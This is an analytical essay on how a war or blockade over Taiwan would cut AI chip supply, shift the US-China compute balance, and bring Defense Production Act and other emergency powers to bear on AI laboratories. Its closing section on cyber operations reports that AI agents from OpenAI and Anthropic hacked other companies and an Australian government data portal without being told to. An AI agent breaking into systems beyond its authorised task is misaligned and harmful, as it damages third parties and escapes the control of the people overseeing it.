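A war over Taiwan would also cause a global recession. In a February 2026 report carried by Insurance Journal, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output, and that a year-long blockade would cost 5.3% of world output. The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its website Vision of Humanity, estimates $10 trillion for a full-scale conflict and $2.7 trillion for a blockade. The most severe figure is the one for the United States that Jacobs takes from a 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association.

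| Estimate | War | Blockade or loss of Taiwan's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, world | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| Bloomberg Economics, United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| Institute for Economics and Peace, world | $10 trillion | −2.8% |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, United States | Not given | −11% |

The estimates for war agree more closely than those for a blockade. The institute estimates that a blockade would shrink Taiwan's economy by nearly 40%, three times Bloomberg's 12.5%, but its estimate of the world's loss is about half of Bloomberg's. They probably disagree about how far a chip shortage spreads. Bloomberg assumes that factories lose output in line with their supply of chips, since a car can't leave the plant if it lacks even a one-dollar part. On that assumption, a blockade cuts production of advanced electronics by 60% and of cars and home electronics by 30%. Stockpiles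 and substitutes would reduce these losses, but a war could cause larger ones. Bloomberg calculates that world output would fall by more than 15% if a war stopped all chip-dependent production.

These percentages can't be converted into a delay for AI, because they mostly reflect lost phones, cars, machinery and trade. They also understate the shock to AI hardware, since Bloomberg assumes a 62% loss of advanced logic chips, while nearly all the supply of AI chips would stop. A recession would not reduce compute further while chips were scarce. With only 3% or 10% of the usual chips on sale, buyers would take all of them even if their budgets had fallen by half. Budgets would limit purchases only once chips were available again.

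### Would AI investment survive a crash?

Share prices would fall steeply. Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* cites models by the investment research firm BCA Research in which the S&P 500 index of large American companies drops 40% in a full conflict and 10% in a blockade. The blockade figure looks low for a year-long outage. The largest technology companies make up more than 30% of the index. Bloomberg Economics warns that a crash and a slump in AI investment could make the damage worse than its model shows.

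AI companies would enter the crisis with little money to spare. The large cloud companies spend most of their operating profits on infrastructure, and OpenAI's president has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. A company that depends on new investment to pay such bills could fail within months if that investment stopped.

If an AI company went bankrupt in the crash, the chips it used would keep running. The cloud company that owns the servers would rent them to someone else, probably at a higher price because nobody could buy new ones. The crash would change who controls the installed chips and might break up some research teams, but it would not reduce the number of chips. Demand for AI was also growing fast enough that some of it would survive a deep recession. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30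 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

The danger to AI timelines comes at the restart. Someone has to order new fabs and packaging lines in the middle of the crisis, years before they earn anything, and TSMC will not expand for customers who may be unable to pay. If the slump leaves chip production at half its pre-war level when the outage ends, and growth then resumes at 2.5 times a year, the stock falls a further nine months behind in the long run:

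extra delay = ln(2) / ln(2.5) = 0.76 years

If spending stays flat instead, compute still grows, because each dollar buys better chips. If performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate of 49% a year, every year of flat spending would add almost seven months to the hardware delay. Part of that improvement comes from TSMC's newest processes, so it would probably be slower after a war that destroyed the fabs that run them.

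A blockade that ends with the fabs intact would probably do little lasting harm to investment. There would be a known supplier, a long queue of buyers and high prices for compute, which are good conditions for raising money. After a war, private investors would have to pay for replacement fabs during a deep recession, and they could lose their market if Taiwan's plants reopened. Few would invest on the necessary scale unless a government promised to buy the chips or cover the losses.

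## Whether the United States or China would lose more computing power

The United States would lose far more of its future chip supply than China would, because American companies buy most of the AI chips that Taiwan makes. But three years into a war that destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the United States would probably still have more than three times China's compute, because it starts with about seven times as much and China can make few AI chips of its own. China could take the lead in the early 2030s, but only if its chip industry grew very fast.

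### Why the balance matters

The delays calculated so far are for the world as a whole. But powerful AI arrives when the first developer anywhere builds it, so a conflict that mainly held back the leading country would cause a shorter delay than one that held back every country equally. Suppose American companies would reach a milestone in 2032 and Chinese companies in 2033. If a war delays the Americans by two years and the Chinese by six months, China gets there first, in mid-2033, and the world's delay is 1.5 years instead of two.

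The balance also affects how threatened each government feels. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's power will come to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. It warns that a state expecting a rival to pull far ahead may sabotage the rival's AI projects or attack its data centres while it still can.

Hsiao, in her Council on Foreign Relations article, notes that most observers measure the American lead in AI models in months, not years, although the United States has several times as much compute as China. A moderate shift in the balance of chips might therefore change which country has the best models.

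### The case that the West would lose more

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that an invasion of Taiwan would damage the West's AI much more than China's, and want the United States to make advanced AI chips at home. The claim is very probably right for new chips. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, and TSMC makes OpenAI's first in-house chip. China's newest AI chips come mostly from SMIC, whose fabs are on the mainland and might survive a war over Taiwan undamaged.

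The American disadvantage could grow with time. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that the country would be much more vulnerable to a disruption if China stopped depending on Taiwan's factories significantly sooner than the United States did.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* tentatively makes the opposite case. China also gets much of its compute from Taiwan, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling. American companies would keep the chips they already had and could still get new ones from Arizona and Intel. If each side disabled the other's fabs, nobody would be making chips, and the country with more existing chips might be ahead. The essay concludes that the balance depends on how quickly each country's own production grows.

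Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate seems to support the essay, but it covers chips used throughout the economy, so it is weak evidence about AI compute in particular.

### What each country has

Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales* explains that a chip's H100-equivalent is the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second divided by the figure for Nvidia's H100. This measures theoretical performance, which can differ from performance in use.

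Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. The world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and would have about 50 million at the end of 2026 at the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year. At those shares, the United States would have about 36 million and China about 5 million.

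The Chinese figure is probably too high. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies that China had only about 2 million at the end of 2025. The American figure may be too low if ownership matters more than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of their data centres are abroad.

Roughly a third of China's stock seems to have arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two methods. One added up the chips reported as diverted in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales. The range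 is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

A war would leave these chips in China but probably stop most new deliveries, which came to about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, which the smuggling estimate leaves out. The US government could order American cloud companies to cut them off almost at once.

### How many AI chips China can make

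Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that China produces. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's expected 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's to 23 million.

Even this output depends on foreign parts. In 2024 Huawei breached export controls by using a shell company to buy about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames the breach on TSMC's lack of basic due diligence. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. About 990,000 of its chips that year could use Chinese memory.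 Each has half the computing power of an H100, so together they would equal only about 500,000 H100s.

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit for now. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei could get from Chinese makers. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but Huawei's slower chips will then hold it back more. Nvidia's chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of memory in 2026 and about 9 times as much in 2028. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia's advantage over Huawei's output from Chinese high-bandwidth memory:

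2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei would then make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028.

Chinese chips are slower partly because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

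Huawei probably used smaller pieces of silicon in its Ascend 950 because of low yields. The chip has two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each, while Huawei's previous chip had two of 665. Epoch AI uses the example of a defect rate that spoils 30% of Huawei's phone processors. At that rate, the smaller size would raise the share of working pieces from 18% to 35%, but it leaves less room for circuits on each piece.

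Huawei's software is also a problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia when it couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. In a war, Chinese developers would have no new Nvidia chips and would have to make Huawei's software work, so the software could improve faster than in peacetime.

Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. None of these forecasts accounts for a war. In a war, Chinese factories would probably lose access to foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals, although Beijing could order the factories to prioritize AI chips.

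### The rules on chip sales to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it extended the restrictions to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. It lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then limited imports of the chip.

A newer rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security covers exports of Nvidia's much faster H200. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, criticises the rule for giving no method of judging whether a sale would take chips away from American customers. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the controls had formally loosened, but that the effect on shipments was uncertain. In November, the US government tightened controls with rules against Chinese use of American compute abroad.

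AI chips sold to China before a war would matter a lot, because China would keep them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### Three years after a cut-off

After a cut-off, each country has the chips it had before plus the new ones it can still get. The world outside China made roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, with 23 million from Nvidia and several million more from Google, Amazon and AMD. If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs at the start of 2027, supply outside China would be 3% of that amount in the first year, 12% in the second and 30% in the third, under the recovery path described earlier. In this scenario, the United States gets 80% of that supply, the same as its present share of compute outside China.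 China imports nothing and makes 1, 2 and 5 million H100-equivalents in those three years, an optimistic path that includes Huawei's Chinese competitors.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 36 | 5 |
| New chips in year 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| New chips in year 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| New chips in year 3 | 7.2 | 5 |
| Stock after three years | 46.8 | 13 |

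The American lead shrinks from about 7:1 to 3.6:1. If 10% of the original chips broke down each year, the lead would be 3.2:1. If China had instead bought an extra three million H200s before the war, it would be 2.9:1, counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent.

In peacetime, with growth of 2.5 times a year, the American stock would have reached about 560 million. The United States would therefore lose more than 90% of the compute it would have had, while China would lose only its imports and any production the war disrupts at its own factories. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the West would lose more, but the United States would still have more compute than China.

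For the lead to change hands within three years, China would need to make:

yearly output = (US stock + US new chips − Chinese stock) / years = (36 + 10.8 − 5) / 3 ≈ 14 million

That is about 13 times what all Chinese companies together make in 2026, and China would have to reach it in the first year of the war. In its optimistic case, Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce on that scale only in 2030.

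China is more likely to overtake the United States in a longer outage. Suppose China makes 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and doubles its output in each of the next two years, while production outside China climbs back to its 2026 level by 2032. China's stock of computing power then passes the American stock in 2032, the sixth year after the loss. If Chinese output instead grows by only 50% in each of those two years, the United States is still ahead at the end of 2032, with 101 million H100-equivalents to China's 84 million.

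The answer also depends on when a war starts. If it began in 2030, the United States would have a much larger stock of computing power, but China would also have factories that could add to its own stock quickly from the first month.

### If Taiwan's chips become part of a settlement

If a blockade ends in a bargain, China could gain access to Taiwan's chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that an American government that didn't yet take advanced AI seriously might not mind much, and might even welcome a new market for American companies.

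If a one-year blockade is followed by the restart described earlier, Taiwan delivers about six months' worth of chips in the second year and a full year's worth in the third, a total of 45 million H100-equivalents at the 2026 rate. If China gets none of them, the United States ends the three years with about 73 million and China with 13 million, a lead of 5.6 to 1. If the settlement gives China a quarter of the chips, the totals are 64 million and 24 million, and the lead shrinks to 2.6 to 1.

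The US lead is smaller here than in the war that destroyed the fabs, although both countries have more compute. A president who cared mainly about staying ahead of China might therefore prefer a longer blockade to a settlement on these terms.

China might not buy its full quarter. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so the state would probably have to pay for many of the chips. Access to ASML's most advanced machines would add little to China's compute in the first few years, but it would be a larger concession in the long run because it would remove the lithography limit that holds back every chip SMIC makes.

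## What emergency powers could do to AI companies

In an emergency, the US president could quickly give the government priority for data-centre capacity and new AI chips. It is much less clear whether he could force a laboratory to train a model, and no court has ruled on the question. He has no general power to take over an AI company, because Congress let the broadest seizure powers expire in 1953.

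### The parts of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA, which had seven titles, in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Title II let the president requisition property for national defence, from materials to whole factories, in return for compensation. Titles IV, V and VI covered prices and wages, labour disputes, and credit. Congress let these four titles expire in 1953, the year the fighting ended, but the other three are still in force.

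| Part | Power | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Title I, priorities | Put government orders first | Rent cloud capacity ahead of other customers |
| Title I, allocation | Decide who gets scarce goods and services | Divide up the few new AI chips |
| Title III | Make loans, purchases and subsidies | Pay for packaging plants in Arizona |
| Title VII | Demand information, approve agreements between companies | Count chips, let rival laboratories cooperate |

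Agencies routinely use priority orders. Under these orders, the government buys the same product as everyone else but gets it first, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026). The allocation power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, so its limits are largely untested.

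Federal regulations allow three kinds of allocation orders. A set-aside could require a cloud company to reserve a fifth of its capacity for government work. A directive could require TSMC's Arizona site to make AI chips instead of phone chips. An allotment could cap the number of AI chips a social-media company may use for advertising.

To control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without causing hardship in that market. If a blockade had stopped 97% of new AI chips, both would be easy to show. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controlling general distribution, not for a single priority order.

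Title III lets the president make or guarantee loans, subsidise production, or promise to buy goods from a factory that doesn't exist yet, such as a replacement fab. Purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for one shortage normally need an act of Congress, though the president can waive that requirement in a national emergency.

DPA funding has been small by the standards of the chip industry. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion since 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for 2027, mostly for areas such as chemicals, minerals and missiles. Even if all of it went to chips, it would pay for one advanced fab and part of another.

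Money also takes time to increase production. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that Trump invoked the DPA on 22 October 2026 to support oil production and refining, as the Iran war drove up fuel prices. An energy adviser quoted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* said American refineries had no spare capacity, so the money could not add production in the short term. Advanced packaging would have the same problem in the first year of an outage.

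Title VII lets the government demand information from companies. The Biden administration used it to order AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). That order is no longer in force, but a wartime government could issue a similar one to find out who has which chips before allocating them.

The same title lets competitors make agreements that might otherwise break antitrust law. The president must first find that conditions may threaten national defence. Trump did so in a memorandum of 11 June 2026, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. After such a finding, officials could invite AI companies to share research or pool compute, but these agreements are voluntary.

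### An order for data-centre capacity

Suppose a cloud company runs 500,000 H100-equivalents. The armed forces already rent 50,000 of them under priority orders, and other customers rent the rest. A month into a blockade of Taiwan, the Pentagon orders another 100,000 for a year.

The Pentagon first has to determine that the work is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The law gives this decision to the president, who has delegated it to several departments, so he doesn't have to sign each order. The law defines national defence to include military production, energy, space and homeland security, so an AI programme for the armed forces would easily qualify.

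The order then gets one of two ratings, DO or DX. Most rated orders are DO, and the Pentagon's leaders reserve DX for a few of the most urgent programmes. Both go ahead of unrated commercial orders, and DX goes ahead of DO. The new order could take units from ordinary customers with either rating, but it would need a DX rating to take any of the 50,000 that the armed forces already rent.

The company has to accept or reject the order in writing within a few weeks at most. If it can't deliver on time, it must say when it could. It may normally refuse to provide a service it doesn't offer, or to sell to a buyer who won't meet its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can overrule the refusal. Wilfully disobeying the law is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

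In a chip shortage the company would have almost nothing idle, so the capacity would have to come from other customers:

share of unrated capacity displaced = 100,000 / 450,000 = 22%

The cloud company would largely decide which customers lose out. If one of them is a leading AI laboratory, the order could slow research the government wants to speed up. The Pentagon could avoid this by giving the laboratory a rated contract. The laboratory would then have to use the same rating when it rented capacity for that contract, which would put it ahead of the cloud company's other customers.

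A rating also passes down the supply chain. If the cloud company needs more chips to fill the order, it can place a rated order with Nvidia, and Nvidia can place one with TSMC's fab in Arizona. The rating has no legal force at a fab in Taiwan or a memory plant in South Korea. Rated orders move existing chips and American production from one user to another without adding to the total.

The government pays for what it orders. The company can't charge it more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. At an assumed price of $3 per H100-equivalent an hour:

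yearly cost = 100,000 × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $2.6 billion

If the outage doubled rental prices, the cost would double too. The Pentagon could afford that, but it would be more than the $1 billion Congress set aside in 2025 for all DPA energy projects, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

The displaced customers probably could not win damages for breach of contract. The DPA protects companies from liability for the results of obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied this protection to the planemaker McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because military production took priority during the Vietnam War. The protection does not require the government to compensate the customer, whether it is an airline like Eastern or a start-up that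 loses its servers.

The government would have a harder time getting capacity on a laboratory's own research cluster. Under the regulations, a company may refuse a priority order for something that it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A laboratory may never have rented out the cluster on which it trains new models, so it could refuse on these grounds, unlike the cloud company, which sells computing time every day. The government would then probably need to use the allocation power or have the Commerce Department overrule the refusal.

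### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA to change the terms on which Anthropic supplies its model, Claude. Anthropic's contract barred the armed forces from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed in January that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to comply. Officials threatened to invoke the DPA and to declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

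Rozenshtein points out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because a DPA order would treat Claude as essential to national defence while the supply-chain designation would treat its maker as a danger to national defence. Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and chosen the designation, giving the armed forces six months to stop using Claude. Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). The courts therefore had no DPA order to rule on.

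The legal question was whether Claude without the contract's restrictions would be the same product. The government could argue that it wanted the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. The allocation power covers services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary, which fits a change of terms well. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein finds neither argument decisive but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

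### Could the government order a new model?

An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some agencies have claimed that the DPA lets them order products a company doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and it didn't. The Supreme Court has also become more sceptical of presidents who claim sweeping powers under vaguely worded laws.

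The government's best answer is that the DPA defines the development of a critical technology item as a service. Rozenshtein doubts that this would settle the matter. He compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which grants powers of compulsion, than the FBI had under a general law about court orders.

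Forced retraining also raises a free-speech question. If training decisions are like an editor's choices, an order to change them might compel a company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has recognized that some choices made by algorithms count as protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

In a Taiwan war, the government would more likely want a stronger model than one with its safety training removed. Its legal case for ordering one would then depend on whether the company already sells model training. A laboratory that trains custom models for paying customers would struggle to deny that it offers this service, while one that sells only access to finished models would have a better argument. Even a valid order would have limited practical effect, because the DPA doesn't require individual researchers to stay in their jobs. A laboratory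 also can't guarantee that a new method will work, though it can provide computing time by a fixed date.

The government could also demand a copy of a model's weights, which would let it run the model on its own computers without the company's restrictions or help. Laboratories that keep their weights secret don't normally sell copies. The allocation power might cover a temporary licence to run the model on government servers, especially if the company already installs its models in other companies' data centres. Taking the weights permanently would look more like requisitioning property, and the power to do that expired in 1953. Weights are also trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property, so the government would probably owe many billions of dollars in compensation for a leading model. The information power in Title VII is a weak basis for demanding weights, because reporting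 on a model differs from handing it over.

A company that objects to an order would probably obey it under protest and ask a judge to suspend it, which a judge can do within days. Often, though, the threat of an order would be enough to make a company comply. Rozenshtein notes that when Hegseth threatened Anthropic, other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

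### Expiry and renewal

As of early December 2026, most of the DPA expires on 11 December. Congress has never made the law permanent and has renewed it more than 50 times. The most recent renewals have been short:

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Let the law lapse until November, then extended it to 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | Extended it to 30 September 2026 |
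| 30 September 2026 | Extended it to 11 December 2026 |

A stopgap spending law set the latest date (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed it on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office is preparing for another stopgap, through 31 March. That stopgap would probably extend the DPA again, though this isn't automatic.

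Some powers would survive a lapse of the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire. They include the protection from lawsuits and the rules for agreements between companies, so laboratories could still cooperate with each other if the government approved. The government would need a renewal or another legal basis to use priority orders, allocation, Title III money or the power to demand information.

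The DPA Modernization Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would extend the law to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. The bill would allow Title I orders only during a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would make it harder to threaten a laboratory in peacetime, but it would matter little in a war over Taiwan because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

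The bill would also let the DPA fund carry over $2 billion of uncommitted money from year to year, up from $750 million. For purchases and subsidies above a threshold, officials would have to notify the relevant committees but would no longer need an act of Congress. These changes would help a government that wanted to start building packaging plants before a conflict.

Congress could also write narrower rules for AI. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected when Hegseth threatened Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Warren as saying Congress did not pass the DPA to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies". Democrats will have majorities in the new Congress in January, so they will have more influence over any longer-term renewal of the DPA.

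### Seizing a plant or a company

The Selective Service Act of 1948, best known for military conscription, also lets the president order supplies for the armed forces. If a company refuses, the government can take over its plant and run it, paying fair compensation. A similar law applies when the country is at war or war is imminent. When the DPA lapsed in 1990 and 1991, President George H. W. Bush used laws of this kind to keep priority orders going during the Gulf War.

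The Selective Service Act applies better to a chip plant than to an AI laboratory. It covers "articles or materials", which clearly include processors for military computers. A court might not extend the phrase to rented computing time or to research on a future model. Seizing a laboratory's building would also be of little use if the researchers left.

A president who acts without such a law is limited by the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. That April, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger American troops. Truman claimed the authority as president and commander-in-chief. The government did not use the requisition power then available under the DPA because it considered the procedure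 too slow.

The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. It held that no statute authorized the seizure and that the war did not give the president the power to take private property to keep production going. The government returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have often followed, that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's wishes.

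By that standard, a president who seized an AI company without a statute would be in a weak position, because Congress once gave presidents a broad requisition power and chose to let it expire. The government could argue that letting a power expire is different from forbidding its use, but Truman lost even though Congress had not banned such seizures outright.

Congress could change this quickly. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, it passed the First War Powers Act, which gave Roosevelt wide powers to reorganize the government and make war contracts. After a Chinese attack on American forces, a law allowing the government to take over AI companies might pass just as fast. If no Americans had died in a quarantine or blockade, Congress might remain divided, and the limits set by the steel case would matter more.

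### Sanctions and communications

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat. In a Taiwan conflict, he could use it to stop American companies from renting compute to Chinese customers anywhere in the world. The act would not let him tell an American AI lab what to build. The Supreme Court has already limited the act by striking down the core of the tariffs Trump imposed under it.

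The Communications Act of 1934 might give the president more power over data centres. In a war or under threat of war, the president can close or take control of facilities for wire communication, with compensation to their owners. Congress wrote this for telephone and telegraph companies. The network equipment in a data centre might count as such a facility, but it would be hard to argue that the thousands of processors that train a model do too.

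### China's mobilization law

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since July 2010, gives the state much broader powers. The government can mobilize the whole country or part of it when China's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat, which would cover a conflict over Taiwan. It can then requisition equipment, buildings and other civilian resources from companies and individuals, who can refuse only in narrow cases. Companies must also accept military production tasks. The law promises compensation for requisitioned property, but a Chinese company would have little chance of getting a court to stop an order, as US steel companies did in 1952. Beijing would therefore face much less legal uncertainty than Washington if it took over data centres or told Alibaba and DeepSeek to work together, though the Chinese companies would still have far fewer chips than their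 US rivals.

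## Whether a war would lead governments to direct frontier AI

A president with power over AI companies may choose not to use it. In peacetime, the chance that the US government takes charge of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) within the next two years is perhaps 10%. A quarantine of Taiwan would add about 3 percentage points, a year-long blockade about 13, and a war that destroys its chip fabs about 28. There seems to be no published forecast of this, so these numbers are judgments based on what presidents did in earlier wars and how Washington treats AI now.

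State direction here means that a government decides what the leading laboratories train and which compute they use. Buying models for the armed forces, guarding data centres and testing models for safety don't count, because the laboratories would still choose what to build.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known prediction that a government will direct frontier AI comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter "IV. The Project", he expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily. He doesn't think the government would have to nationalize the laboratories, which might work for the Pentagon much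 as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies.

Aschenbrenner argues that start-ups can't protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also thinks competing laboratories would struggle to slow down together if a model looked dangerous. He expects officials to act late and then abruptly, as they did over Covid in early 2020, when the United States went from indifference to emergency spending of more than 10% of GDP within weeks.

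In his forecast, frightening demonstrations of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, would be enough to bring frontier AI under state direction without a war. If he is right, state direction is already likely in peacetime, and a war can't add much to its probability.

So far, Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done better than his political ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that by May 2026 most of his predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. But the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a national AI project. Some of the deadlines are still a year or two away. Even so, AI has advanced roughly as he expected without the government response he predicted, which suggests that better models alone may not bring about state control.

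### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The Commission also wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the defense secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for government orders.

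According to Cleveland's *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), the commissioners approved the whole report unanimously. A commissioner could have approved it while doubting some of its 32 recommendations, so the vote is weaker support for any one of them than unanimity suggests. A year and a half later, according to Dubach, Congress had not provided funding on anything close to the scale Aschenbrenner predicted.

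Not everyone who calls for a new Manhattan Project for AI wants the state to direct research. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, by an American general and a CSIS researcher, proposes that the Army help build data centres and power plants, protect them from spies and train workers, while companies continue to do the research. It argues that AI now advances through known methods, better data and more chips, so it needs a large network of firms more than a secret city of scientists. So a president could announce a Manhattan Project for AI early in a war and still let the laboratories decide what to train.

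Security concerns could also increase the government's involvement. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory and argues that this justifies a larger government role, though it concedes that a national project would be hard to set up. A war with China would make this argument much more persuasive. Officials who decide which researchers get clearance and which buildings they work in would also gain influence over the research, even if their job was only to protect it.

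### What AI can do in cyber operations

In 2024, the military value of frontier AI was mostly a prediction. Since then, AI agents have broken into real computer systems without being told to. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had hacked other companies, according to *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times). OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government data portal, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times).

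American officials have begun to describe AI labs as part of the country's defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best protection was for American labs to stay ahead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The accidental break-ins show that the models are skilled, but a commander needs an attack to hit a chosen target at a chosen time, and an agent that enters the wrong network by accident is a liability. The armed forces could also use existing models for cyber operations without having any influence over how the next one is developed. Bessent's argument is even a reason to leave the laboratories alone as long as they keep their lead.

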